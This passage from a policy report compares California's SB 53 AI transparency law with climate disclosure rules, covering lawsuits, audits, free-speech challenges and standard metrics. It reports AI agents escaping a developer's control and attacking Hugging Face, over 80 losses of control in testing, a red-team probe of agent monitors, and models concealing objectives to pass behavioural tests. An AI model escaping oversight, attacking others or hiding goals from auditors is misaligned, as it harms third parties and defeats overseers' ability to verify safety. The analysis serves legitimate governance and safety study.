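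OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It had published assessments under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project said these did not cover loss of control. This allegation looks stronger than the first, because anyone can check whether a system card lists a tier. OpenAI may have assigned tiers internally without publishing them. The main question would then be whether its model reports met SB 53's duty to summarise risk assessments.

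California Attorney General Rob Bonta had by then opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack. His office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter to the case because the unfair competition law lets the state rely on violations of other laws. The unfair competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but the number of violations can be large.

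The state alleges that OpenAI promised robust monitoring and secure test environments but failed to follow its own internal policies. According to the complaint:

- Hundreds of AI agents took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days.
- OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.
- OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.
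- OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits it made from the current ones, according to Newsday's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. It said it had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

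OpenAI has not yet answered these allegations in court. The case resembles the one against DWS because the state is comparing a published account of a process with internal records. But the public learned of the attack because it had a victim outside the company. A developer whose monitoring failed without hurting anyone else would be much harder to catch. No court had imposed a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026.

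### What securities filings add

A false statement about safety can also violate securities law. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have reported to the SEC for years, and Infobae reported on a securities filing by Anthropic in October 2026. If a company misleads investors about something material, both the SEC and private parties who lost money can bring a case, whereas SB 53 doesn't let private parties sue. The rules are strictest for the document a company uses to offer new shares to the public, because investors who sue over it don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

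The sums can also be much larger. Gallagher puts OpenAI's value at $730 billion. If the company were listed, a 1% fall in its value would cost shareholders $7.3 billion, or 7,300 times SB 53's maximum fine. Courts would award only part of that, since damages go to investors who bought while the false statement inflated the price.

However, securities law protects investors, so a danger to other people counts only if it also matters to investors. Companies also protect themselves by listing every imaginable danger in general terms, and courts often treat vague boasts as too general for investors to rely on. In 2024, the SEC imposed its first penalties for false claims about AI on two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000. They had exaggerated their use of AI, and such claims are easier to disprove than a claim that a model is safe.

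### Proposals for outside audits

SB 53 does not require an audit. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's framework duties, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose broader audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors would test a developer's safety claims and practices using confidential information, such as training records, staff interviews and the inner workings of models. They would examine the whole company, because a model can do harm before anyone outside can use it. Their findings would expire when important conditions changed, since a new model can make a recent audit misleading.

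The proposal has four assurance levels. The first matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. The second gives auditors more confidential information and a view of the whole company, and Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach it soon. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not feasible yet, so a developer that met the near-term goal could still deceive its auditor.

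Brundage and colleagues also want a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American financial auditors. They want new ways of paying the auditors as well. An auditor that depends on a developer for its fees has a reason to be lenient.

In one of two early trials of close access, an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Someone checking only Anthropic's documents could have confirmed that the monitoring existed, but would probably have missed these vulnerabilities.

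METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Under their proposal, developers could remove sensitive information from the reports but not unfavourable findings. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give evaluators employee-like access.

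Better access doesn't fix weak standards. Gallagher points out that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its Frontier Compliance Framework, because the document makes so few firm demands. In financial auditing, companies don't write the accounting standards they have to meet. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that AI changes too quickly for legislators to write good standards, and Gallagher thinks he is probably right. An expert body under government supervision could write them instead, but none exists yet. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that OpenAI's policy blueprint relies on audits that have no established methods or certified assessors.

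### Can behavioural tests verify safety?

A more basic objection is that some safety claims may be impossible to verify by watching what a model does. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) gives the example of a model that conceals an objective during testing and so produces the same answers as a model without one.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. A model without one always passes the test, and a model with one passes 95% of the time because it recognises the test. After a pass, the probability is

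(0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 9.5%

The auditor has learned almost nothing. More tests help only if they catch the model in different ways.

Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests work for many other claims. For example, a test can show that a model is able to give expert help with a weapon. For hidden objectives, they suggest adding evidence from inside the model, such as probes, simple programs trained to detect deception in a model's internal activity. In one study, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. At those rates, if only one response in 1,000 is deceptive, about ten out of every eleven alarms will be false. Seth and Sankarapu don't think such methods are ready to close the gap on their own.

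Their criticism of SB 53 goes a little too far. They say it keeps the safety claims of the vetoed SB 1047 but drops the means of verification, including civil penalties. SB 53 does have civil penalties, and it doesn't require developers to prove that a model has no hidden objective. The objection applies more strongly to a developer that claims its model has none, or to an auditor that endorses that claim.

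### The White House commitment

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised the White House that they will form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The promise implements a voluntary accord that companies signed with President Trump in September.

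Hiring an auditor is easy to verify but means little until the auditor's access and duties are known. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. If the companies meet both deadlines, the first auditors will start work before they have common standards to audit against.

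## The legal and political history of the SEC rule and the EU cutback

Several of the climate rules have not lasted long enough to be enforced. The SEC gave up on its rule before any company had to follow it. The EU has exempted most of the companies it meant to cover. In November 2026 a federal appeals court found one of California's two climate disclosure laws, and part of the other, likely unconstitutional. Its reasoning could also put SB 53 at risk.

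### How the SEC rule ended

The SEC proposed its climate rule on March 21, 2022. The rule would have required companies to describe their climate risks and report their emissions, in some cases including Scope 3, along with any scenario analysis or internal carbon price. Supporters expected it to give investors more reliable reports that they could compare. Opponents thought it would be very expensive and would overwhelm investors with immaterial detail, and some said the agency had no power to adopt it.

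The final rule of March 6, 2024 was much narrower than the proposal. It dropped Scope 3 and required only larger companies to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions, and only where these were material. Opponents sued anyway in several federal courts, and a judicial panel sent all the cases to the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit. On April 4, the SEC suspended the rule until the litigation was over.

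The court never decided the case. On March 27, 2025, two months after President Trump returned to office, the SEC voted to stop defending the rule. That September, the court put the case on hold until the agency reconsidered the rule or resumed defending it. The SEC proposed to rescind the rule on May 29, 2026 and took comments until August 3. It does not appear to have made a final decision by early December.

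The SEC rule never took effect, so it provides no evidence on whether compulsory disclosure works. At most, it might have changed companies' reports in advance, as the NFRD seems to have changed their conduct. There is little good evidence on whether this happened in the United States. Hejrani's data run to 2022 and so cover the SEC's proposal, but the study compares TCFD supporters with other companies. The proposal applied to both groups, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

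Any effect the SEC rule had on companies' reports before it applied would be hard to isolate. California passed its own climate laws in 2023, and American companies with large European businesses were preparing for the CSRD around then. A company that published a fuller report in 2024 could have been responding to any of the three.

### The SEC's case against its own rule

In its proposal to withdraw the rule, the SEC (2026) argues mainly that it never had authority to adopt the rule. The Securities Act lists 32 items that a company must disclose when offering securities to the public, such as its business, its capital structure and its directors' pay. The Act also lets the SEC require other information "necessary or appropriate in the public interest or for the protection of investors". The agency relied on this clause and similar ones to adopt the rule in 2024. It now argues that the rest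 of the Act limits what it can add, and that detailed climate disclosures fall outside those limits. It also says the rule intruded on corporate governance, which Congress has mostly left to the states.

The clause is broad enough to make the 2024 reading at least plausible, and no court has ruled on either reading. SB 53 doesn't have this weakness, because a legislature wrote its requirements directly. New York's RAISE Act could have it to some extent, because a developer could argue that a Department of Financial Services regulation goes beyond what the Act allows.

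The SEC also says it would rescind the rule even if it had the authority. It argues that the rule imposed large costs for information that only some investors want, and that such costs discourage companies from going public. A coalition of state financial officers supported the rescission, which would save companies an estimated $7.9 billion or more, according to West Kentucky Star's *Financial officers applaud climate rule rescission*. The estimate is a forecast, since no company was yet complying.

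Judging by the New Zealand surveys, such costs are minor for a large listed company and more serious for a small one. The cost argument is therefore strongest against the parts of the rule that applied to almost every company, which were mostly the descriptions of risks and processes. The duty to report emissions already exempted smaller companies.

Another argument is that investors who want climate information can ask for it, and companies that want their money will provide it. Like the similar unravelling argument, this fails when investors can't check what a company tells them. The SEC's experience is also discouraging, since it complained when it adopted the rule in 2024 that more than a decade of looser guidance had often produced boilerplate.

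During the comment period, public pension managers similarly told the SEC that compulsory disclosure provides valuable information that is not always available otherwise, as Chemnick (2026) reports in *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*. Other investor advocates question whether the reversal is legal, and the agency could be back in court over it, according to Law360's *SEC Climate Rule Reversal May Spark Fresh Lawsuit*.

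### The EU cutback

The CSRD did take effect, but only for its first group of companies, mostly those already under the NFRD. They published their first reports in 2025. In February of that year, while many were still writing them, the European Commission proposed to exempt most of the companies due to follow. The EU first postponed the later groups by two years, then permanently narrowed the law with Directive (EU) 2026/470, adopted in February 2026.

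| | CSRD as adopted in 2022 | After Directive (EU) 2026/470 |
|---|---|---|
| Size threshold for EU companies | Any two of: more than 250 employees, more than €50 million in turnover, more than €25 million in assets | More than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover |
| Smaller listed companies | Mostly covered | Exempt |
| Companies covered | About 50,000 | Roughly 5,000 to 7,500 |
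| Outside assurance | Limited, with a plan to move to reasonable | Limited only |

The asset and turnover figures in the first column include the EU's 2023 adjustment for inflation. Most estimates of the share of companies removed are between 85% and 90%. The EU will probably require sustainability reports from fewer companies than it did under the NFRD.

The reporting standards, the ESRS, remain in a shorter form. In December 2025 EFRAG, the body that drafts them, sent the Commission a simplified version that cut the compulsory data points by 61% and removed the voluntary ones. The EU also dropped its plan to add industry-specific standards, but it kept double materiality.

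The case for the cut is mostly about cost. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness called sustainability reporting a heavy burden on companies. The Commission estimated that its whole package, which also weakened a law on abuses in supply chains, would save companies €6.3 billion a year. The cost argument has some merit, at least for companies with small sustainability teams. The first reports from EURO STOXX 50 companies were also vaguer about commitments than earlier ones, so it isn't clear that requiring more detail led to more useful promises.

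The European Central Bank warned in 2025 that removing so many companies from the reporting rules would make climate-related financial risks harder to assess. Investor groups made similar objections, since a bank or fund that wants to know a mid-sized borrower's emissions would have to estimate them or send out its own questionnaire. The European Ombudsman found that the Commission had not properly justified skipping some of its usual steps for preparing a law when it proposed the cut.

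The EU cutback is also concerning because, in research on the NFRD, scores rose most at smaller companies and at those that had previously done little. If those gains were real and not mostly the result of better reporting, the EU has exempted many of the companies that were most likely to improve.

The EU could not have known which, because it decided after only one full round of reports. The new threshold may eventually help answer the question, because researchers could compare companies just above 1,000 employees with those just below, provided that someone other than the companies measures their conduct.

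### California's climate laws in court

California passed two climate disclosure laws in 2023. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue that do business in the state to report their Scope 1 and 2 emissions from 2026 and Scope 3 from 2027. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a report on their climate-related financial risks every two years, along the lines of the TCFD recommendations. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) cites estimates in the court's opinion that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675.

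The US Chamber of Commerce and other business and farming groups sued to block both laws, as Stempel (2026) reports in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*. They mainly argued that the laws violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. The Chamber said that California wanted to "embarrass" companies into supporting its climate policies, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* (2025). The groups also argued that the federal Clean Air Act overrides the laws and that the laws burden trade between states.

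American courts have three tests for laws that compel speech, which Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*:

- Strict scrutiny is the default. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.
- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, which usually means speech connected to a sale or other transaction. The state needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without going further than necessary.
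- The *Zauderer* test, named after a Supreme Court case on lawyers' advertising, is the most lenient. It covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures that reasonably relate to a substantial interest and are not unduly burdensome.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether a court treats the disclosure as commercial speech. In August 2025 a district judge decided that both laws regulate commercial speech and refused to block either. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended SB 261 that November while it considered the appeal. On November 9, 2026, a divided three-judge panel ruled on both laws.

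The court let the Scope 1 and 2 requirements stand. It treated the disclosures as commercial speech because they consist of facts about a company's own operations and matter to investors. It wrote that "emissions disclosures function like product warnings in capital markets". The requirements passed intermediate scrutiny, partly because the court credited studies showing that mandatory reporting cuts emissions by about 7% to 8%, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026).

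That range matches the British and American estimates, but they are less solid than the court's use of them suggests. The British reduction faded after two years, and the reduction at American power plants disappeared when researchers looked at whole companies. Still, the state had to show only that reporting directly advances its interest in lower emissions, and a temporary cut of 8% may be enough.

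The court reached a different result on Scope 3. It considered these emissions too remote from a company's own operations for their disclosure to count as commercial speech, and applied strict scrutiny. Companies would have to collect the data from suppliers or rely on industry averages, and the court doubted that the results would be accurate enough to justify the requirement. The state also submitted no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026).

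This leaves California with a rule like Britain's, which may have pushed some emissions into the supply chain. Deng's study of suppliers whose customers requested their figures is closer to the evidence the state lacked, but it would provide only part of that evidence because those customers had chosen to ask.

SB 261 also failed strict scrutiny. The court said past emissions are facts, whereas the climate-risk reports require companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should affect their strategy. It said SB 261 makes companies answer "a speculative and contested policy question". The state could encourage voluntary reports instead, or regulate emissions directly.

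The ruling is preliminary and decides only which claims are likely to succeed. The district court still has to decide the case and determine whether the Scope 3 requirement can be separated from the rest of SB 253. If it can't, the Scope 1 and 2 requirements could fall as well, even though the first reports were due the day after the ruling. Requests for a rehearing were due around November 23, and the Supreme Court could also take the case.

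### How the free-speech argument would apply to SB 53

The ruling is worrying for SB 53 because the court rejected the part of climate reporting that SB 53 most resembles, a narrative about risks and how a company manages them. The part it upheld was a standard figure for past conduct, which SB 53 lacks. A developer could argue that its assessment of whether a model might help someone build a weapon is also a prediction about a disputed subject, and that the state has no right to make the developer publish it.

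California would have some good replies. One is that much of an AI framework describes what the developer does, such as how it tests models and protects their weights. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they handled topics such as hate speech and misinformation. But according to Sokhansanj and Arnold, the judges suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing policies. This only partly helps SB 53, because a large developer with no framework has to write one.

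The risk assessments are harder to defend. In another 2024 case, the Ninth Circuit blocked a requirement that online services assess the risk of exposing children to harmful content. The court said this turned businesses into "censors for the State", according to AEI. SB 53 deals with mass casualties and very large property damage, so it doesn't require anyone to judge which lawful speech is harmful. But a scientific dispute can also make a disclosure controversial. Courts have struck down cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate on that ground, and experts disagree at least as much about how likely an AI model is to escape human control.

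SB 53's model reports have a clear link to commerce, since they describe a product that the developer is releasing and the restrictions on its use. The link is weaker for models that a developer uses only internally. California successfully argued that Scope 1 and 2 emissions matter to investors, and it could argue the same about internal risks, but SB 53 is not mainly meant to protect investors.

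xAI's pending challenge to AB 2013, a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, may settle some of this. In March 2026 a district judge refused to block the law, reasoning that the summaries are probably commercial speech because they help people compare models. However, he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* test, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later.

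xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse that decision on November 18, and the court had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. In a brief supporting California, described in Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, the institute argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products. A win for California would help SB 53, but less than it might seem, because a list of data sources is more plainly factual than a risk assessment.

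If a court applied even intermediate scrutiny to SB 53, California would need to show that publication directly advances a substantial interest. To defend an emissions disclosure rule, it could cite studies that measured reductions. No comparable study exists for AI frameworks, and the research on narrative reports under the NFRD is divided. The state would probably do better to argue that the public has an interest in the information itself than to claim that publishing it makes models safer.

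California also argued that its climate laws would prevent misleading claims, but the Ninth Circuit found no evidence that companies routinely mislead people when they discuss climate change. To make the same argument for SB 53, the state would need a record of misleading statements by AI developers. The allegations against OpenAI and xAI could be part of that record, but a handful of disputed cases would not show that developers routinely mislead people.

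Under strict scrutiny the state would also have to explain why it didn't regulate developers' conduct directly, as the court said it could have done with emissions. That would be awkward for California because Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have regulated conduct. The legislature then chose disclosure as a lighter burden on companies, though it can be harder to defend under the First Amendment.

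Sokhansanj and Arnold, who wrote before the November ruling, advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements, tie disclosures to particular products, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed question. On this advice, SB 53's safest requirements are probably those to disclose basic facts about each model and to report actual incidents. Requiring a summary of test results is safer than requiring an opinion about what they mean. The duty to comply with a framework regulates conduct, but it would have little to apply to if a court blocked the duty to write one.

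### Federal efforts to override the state AI laws

Congress could pass a federal law that overrides the state laws altogether. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one used indirect methods:

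- It set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.
- It told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment.
- It threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws.
- It asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

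In March 2026 the White House also published recommendations for a law, again asking Congress to override state rules that it considers too burdensome.

These efforts had not stopped the states by late November 2026, when New York was preparing to enforce the RAISE Act and California was monitoring developers' compliance. The Justice Department would probably struggle to argue that existing federal law overrides SB 53, since Congress has never passed a general law on the safety of frontier models. Opponents of California's climate laws could at least cite the Clean Air Act.

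A new federal disclosure law would be a more serious threat to the state frameworks, particularly if it requires less and bars the states from requiring more. In 2026, a bipartisan group in the House introduced a federal disclosure bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act. It would have the Federal Trade Commission decide what developers must publish about the training data of leading models, a much narrower subject than catastrophic risk. A federal law would also face the free-speech problem, because the First Amendment limits Congress as well as California.

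## What carries over from climate reporting to AI framework laws

Some AI researchers treat climate reporting as evidence that compulsory disclosure changes behaviour. Saeri and colleagues describe how climate reporting moved from scattered voluntary reports to the TCFD's common template and then to legal mandates, and place AI at the start of the same process. They write that "when reporting became mandatory, company behavior changed", citing the 8% fall in emissions under the British mandate.

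Britain's disclosure rule produced one of the better results in the climate literature, though the effect faded after two years. But the rule made companies publish a number, while SB 53 mostly makes developers describe what they do. The result carries over only if SB 53 shares whatever made the British rule effective.

### Four conditions behind the 8%

The emissions and mine safety rules that seem to have worked more or less shared four features. Readers could count the outcome, someone other than the company had data on it, some readers had power over the company, and readers could compare the company with similar ones.

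| Condition | British emissions mandate | NFRD | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A countable outcome | Tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent | Indicators of each company's choosing | Summaries of tests of each developer's choosing |
| Independent data | Verified records for each large plant | Little, outside the heaviest emitters | Outside tests of released models; little on internal practice |
| Readers with power | Shareholders | Shareholders, with reports that were hard to compare | The Attorney General, business customers, staff and private investors |
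| Comparable companies | Others in the same industry, reporting in the same unit | Thousands, but few comparable figures | About a dozen, with different tests and thresholds |

SB 53 has no outcome that can be counted. The closest is the critical safety incident, but the law defines the term so narrowly that the attack on Hugging Face didn't qualify. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, has called that omission a mistake.

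Outsiders can test a released AI model more easily than they can measure a steelworks' pollution, because anyone can pay for access to the model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on public models for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. These tests measure what a model can do, but not how carefully the developer supervises its own agents, and outsiders can't run them on a model that the developer uses only in-house.

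Investors are a weaker source of pressure than they were in Britain. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, note that OpenAI and Anthropic were private, so they were exempt from the SEC's ongoing reporting requirements, though not from its fraud rules. A 2012 law made it easier to stay private by raising the shareholder threshold for registration from 500 to 2,000. Listed companies do not tell investors much either. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 filings by American companies announcing AI-related events between November 2022 and September 2025, and nearly all concerned commercial deals or financial results.

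Still, a private investor with a large stake can ask a developer questions directly, and may have more influence than a pension fund that owns 0.1% of an oil company. Anthropic's securities filing in October 2026 also suggests that ordinary shareholders may soon matter more.

According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the state AI laws that passed mirror what the industry already did, while stricter bills failed. This is another reason to expect a small effect, since the companies that already reported a lot changed least under the NFRD.

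SB 53 therefore partly meets some of the conditions and misses the one that matters most for measurement. This makes the British result poor evidence for SB 53, but it doesn't show that SB 53 has no effect. The four conditions come from looking back at a handful of rules, and nobody has tested them separately. Researchers could hardly have measured an improvement under a rule that gave them nothing to measure. The American emissions program also seems to have worked largely through comparisons between facilities, so pressure from investors may not be essential.

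### How AI risk differs from emissions

A factory emits something every day, whereas a catastrophe may never happen. If the chance of a catastrophe, as SB 53 defines it, were 1% a year and the law halved it, the chance of ten years without one would rise from about 90% to about 95%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence that the law had worked.

AI models also change much faster than factories. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and by September the Midas Project was complaining about GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. SB 53 handles this fairly well by tying model reports to each release rather than to a fixed schedule. But if outside pressure takes a year to build, it will concern a model the developer has already replaced. On the other hand, a developer can fix its practices before the next release, while a steelmaker might need ten years to replace a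 furnace.

Companies can publish their carbon emissions without redactions, but some of the most useful details about AI risks are unsafe to publish. A developer that explained exactly how its model had helped someone make a pathogen would be giving others instructions for making one. Commercial secrecy also limits what developers publish. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers to take the conclusions largely on trust.

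Other differences favour the AI laws. Zhu found only twelve developers with published frameworks, while the NFRD covered about 11,700 companies and groups, so one journalist or official can read every framework. But the small number makes statistical analysis harder. The British registry study had only 24 covered companies, and SB 53 covers most leading American developers, leaving few similar ones to compare them with.

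The case against DWS began with a whistleblower, and SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. Under the text in AGORA, a frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager about a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure.

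The whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, and the legislature removed contractors from the bill.

The last advantage is that outsiders can prove that a developer has broken its own framework, because the developer has to follow the methods it publishes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). When xAI released a model that exceeded the company's own numerical limit on a dishonesty test, outsiders could see the problem without a difference-in-differences study. This works only for specific promises, and xAI later deleted the numerical limit.

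### Standard figures

Across 45 countries, climate mandates worked better when they dealt specifically with greenhouse gases and spelled out which emissions to report. The equivalent for AI would be a short list of figures that every large developer calculates the same way. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research is done by AI, how well the developer oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind that estimate, so another developer might get a very different number for the same work.

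The best objection to requiring a standard figure is that companies try to improve the figure rather than what it measures. Some American factories cut their reported pollution by changing how they estimated it, and AI developers would have similar opportunities. One candidate figure is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed using it to set common limits on AI development. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, where models learn to do things like write code and solve science problems. A developer could therefore make its models far more capable while staying within a limit on loss. Kinniment and colleagues report that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting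 harder to measure, so a standard test might be out of date by the time a legislature adopted it.

These are good reasons not to standardise a capability score. They apply less to counts of past events, such as how often an agent left the environment it was meant to stay in. OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing, so a developer can produce such a count when the Attorney General asks.

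However, publishing only the number of escapes would make developers that monitor more look worse. Suppose one developer monitors 90% of its agents' work and finds 18 escapes, while another monitors 10% and finds 5. The first reports more than three times as many, but if the monitored work is typical, it had about 20 escapes in total and the second had about 50. Developers could fix most of this problem by also publishing the share of work they monitor, though an outsider would need to check both numbers.

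Rules requiring counts of past events might also survive a free-speech challenge more easily than rules requiring narrative risk assessments, judging by how the Ninth Circuit treated California's climate laws.

Saeri and colleagues suggest a less demanding approach for the wider economy. Companies would report on a standard set of AI risks, plus others chosen for their sector and role, and match each mitigation to the risk it addresses. Readers could then see which risks a company had left out, but without a count this would still be process disclosure.

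### A list of every change

The British mandate made companies publish the methods behind their figures, which is useful because a company can otherwise lower its reported figure by changing the calculation. No climate study isolates the effect of that requirement, so the case for listing changes in AI frameworks rests more on Zhu's finding that developers did not clearly identify 64% of their material changes.

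SB 53 could require a table with the old wording of each commitment, the new wording, whether the change makes the commitment stronger or weaker, and the reason. Developers would also have to keep old versions online. The work involved is too small to be a serious objection. At ten minutes per change, one employee could list the 44 material changes in xAI's June 2026 revision in about a day.

The more worrying objection is that developers would respond by promising less. If every weakening of a framework appears in a table that journalists will read, a careful lawyer will advise against precise commitments. A developer might also keep a bad test in its framework because dropping it would look like a weakening.

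Some of this would probably happen. But developers already have an incentive to write vague frameworks, since SB 53 makes them comply with whatever they publish and justify material changes. A complete list would add only a little to that incentive, and it would give readers much more information. The reason column also lets developers explain that a test was poor instead of leaving readers to guess. A list can't stop frameworks from becoming vague, though, so the state would have to set a minimum level of detail to prevent that.

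### Outside checks

Independent records probably helped the emissions and mine-safety rules work, and companies that paid for assurance corrected their published figures more often. But Cuomo and colleagues found no extra improvement under the NFRD in countries that required assurance. The climate evidence therefore supports using outside checks to make reports more accurate, but it is weaker evidence that they improve companies' conduct.

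An early draft of SB 53 would have required yearly audits of whether developers followed their own protocols. The audits would have started in 2030 so that enough auditors could enter the business first, according to the California State Assembly, but the legislature dropped the requirement before passing the bill. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* concludes that what remains is "disclosure of intentions", without verified compliance.

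California is moving back towards independent checks on AI. Newsom has signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. In November 2026 his administration recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These recommendations go much further than the two laws, but the legislature would have to pass most of them.

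Critics can fairly reply that nobody knows how to audit some of the most important claims, such as that a model has no hidden objectives. Certifying such claims might do harm by reassuring people, as the certificates for Vale's dams did.

But without solving that problem, an auditor can still check whether the developer finished its tests before the release, whether the monitoring described in the framework exists, and whether it covers the agents that write most of the code. Auditors could start there and state which claims they did not examine. Redaction is a harder problem, as METR's experience at Anthropic shows. SB 53 already requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, so the legislature could let a regulator read them without making anything public.

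### Penalties that grow with the company

The climate research is of little help on penalties. Penalties under the NFRD were small and the directive's results were mixed, but countries differed in too many other ways to tell whether bigger fines would have worked better. The theoretical case for higher fines is clearer, since they raise the expected cost of overclaiming.

For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's cap of 3% of turnover is $600 million, while SB 53's cap is a flat $1 million. If violations had a 10% chance of detection and drew the maximum fine, replacing SB 53's cap with the EU's would raise the expected fine from $100,000 to $60 million.

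AI developers could also respond to larger penalties by saying less, as Canada's oil sands producers did. They have to publish a framework, but they can make its commitments vaguer, for example by replacing "we will not deploy" with "we will consider".

It is probably best to scale only some of the penalties. A developer can't use vague writing to avoid the duties to report an incident, publish a framework on time, or give an accurate standard figure, so large fines for breaking these duties should do little to discourage ambitious promises. The fine for missing a developer's own voluntary target could stay low, as long as the developer admits the miss promptly. This approach makes sense only if the law also contains some duties that developers don't write themselves, and SB 53 has few of them.

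### Which models the law covers

A rule's coverage matters because activity can end up just outside it. At American power companies with plants both above and below the reporting threshold, emissions rose at some of the exempt plants. AI models can fall below a threshold based on computing power even when developers aren't trying to avoid the rule, because developers keep finding ways to train models with less of it.

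This seems to have happened already. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, SB 53's threshold for a frontier model. These included some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

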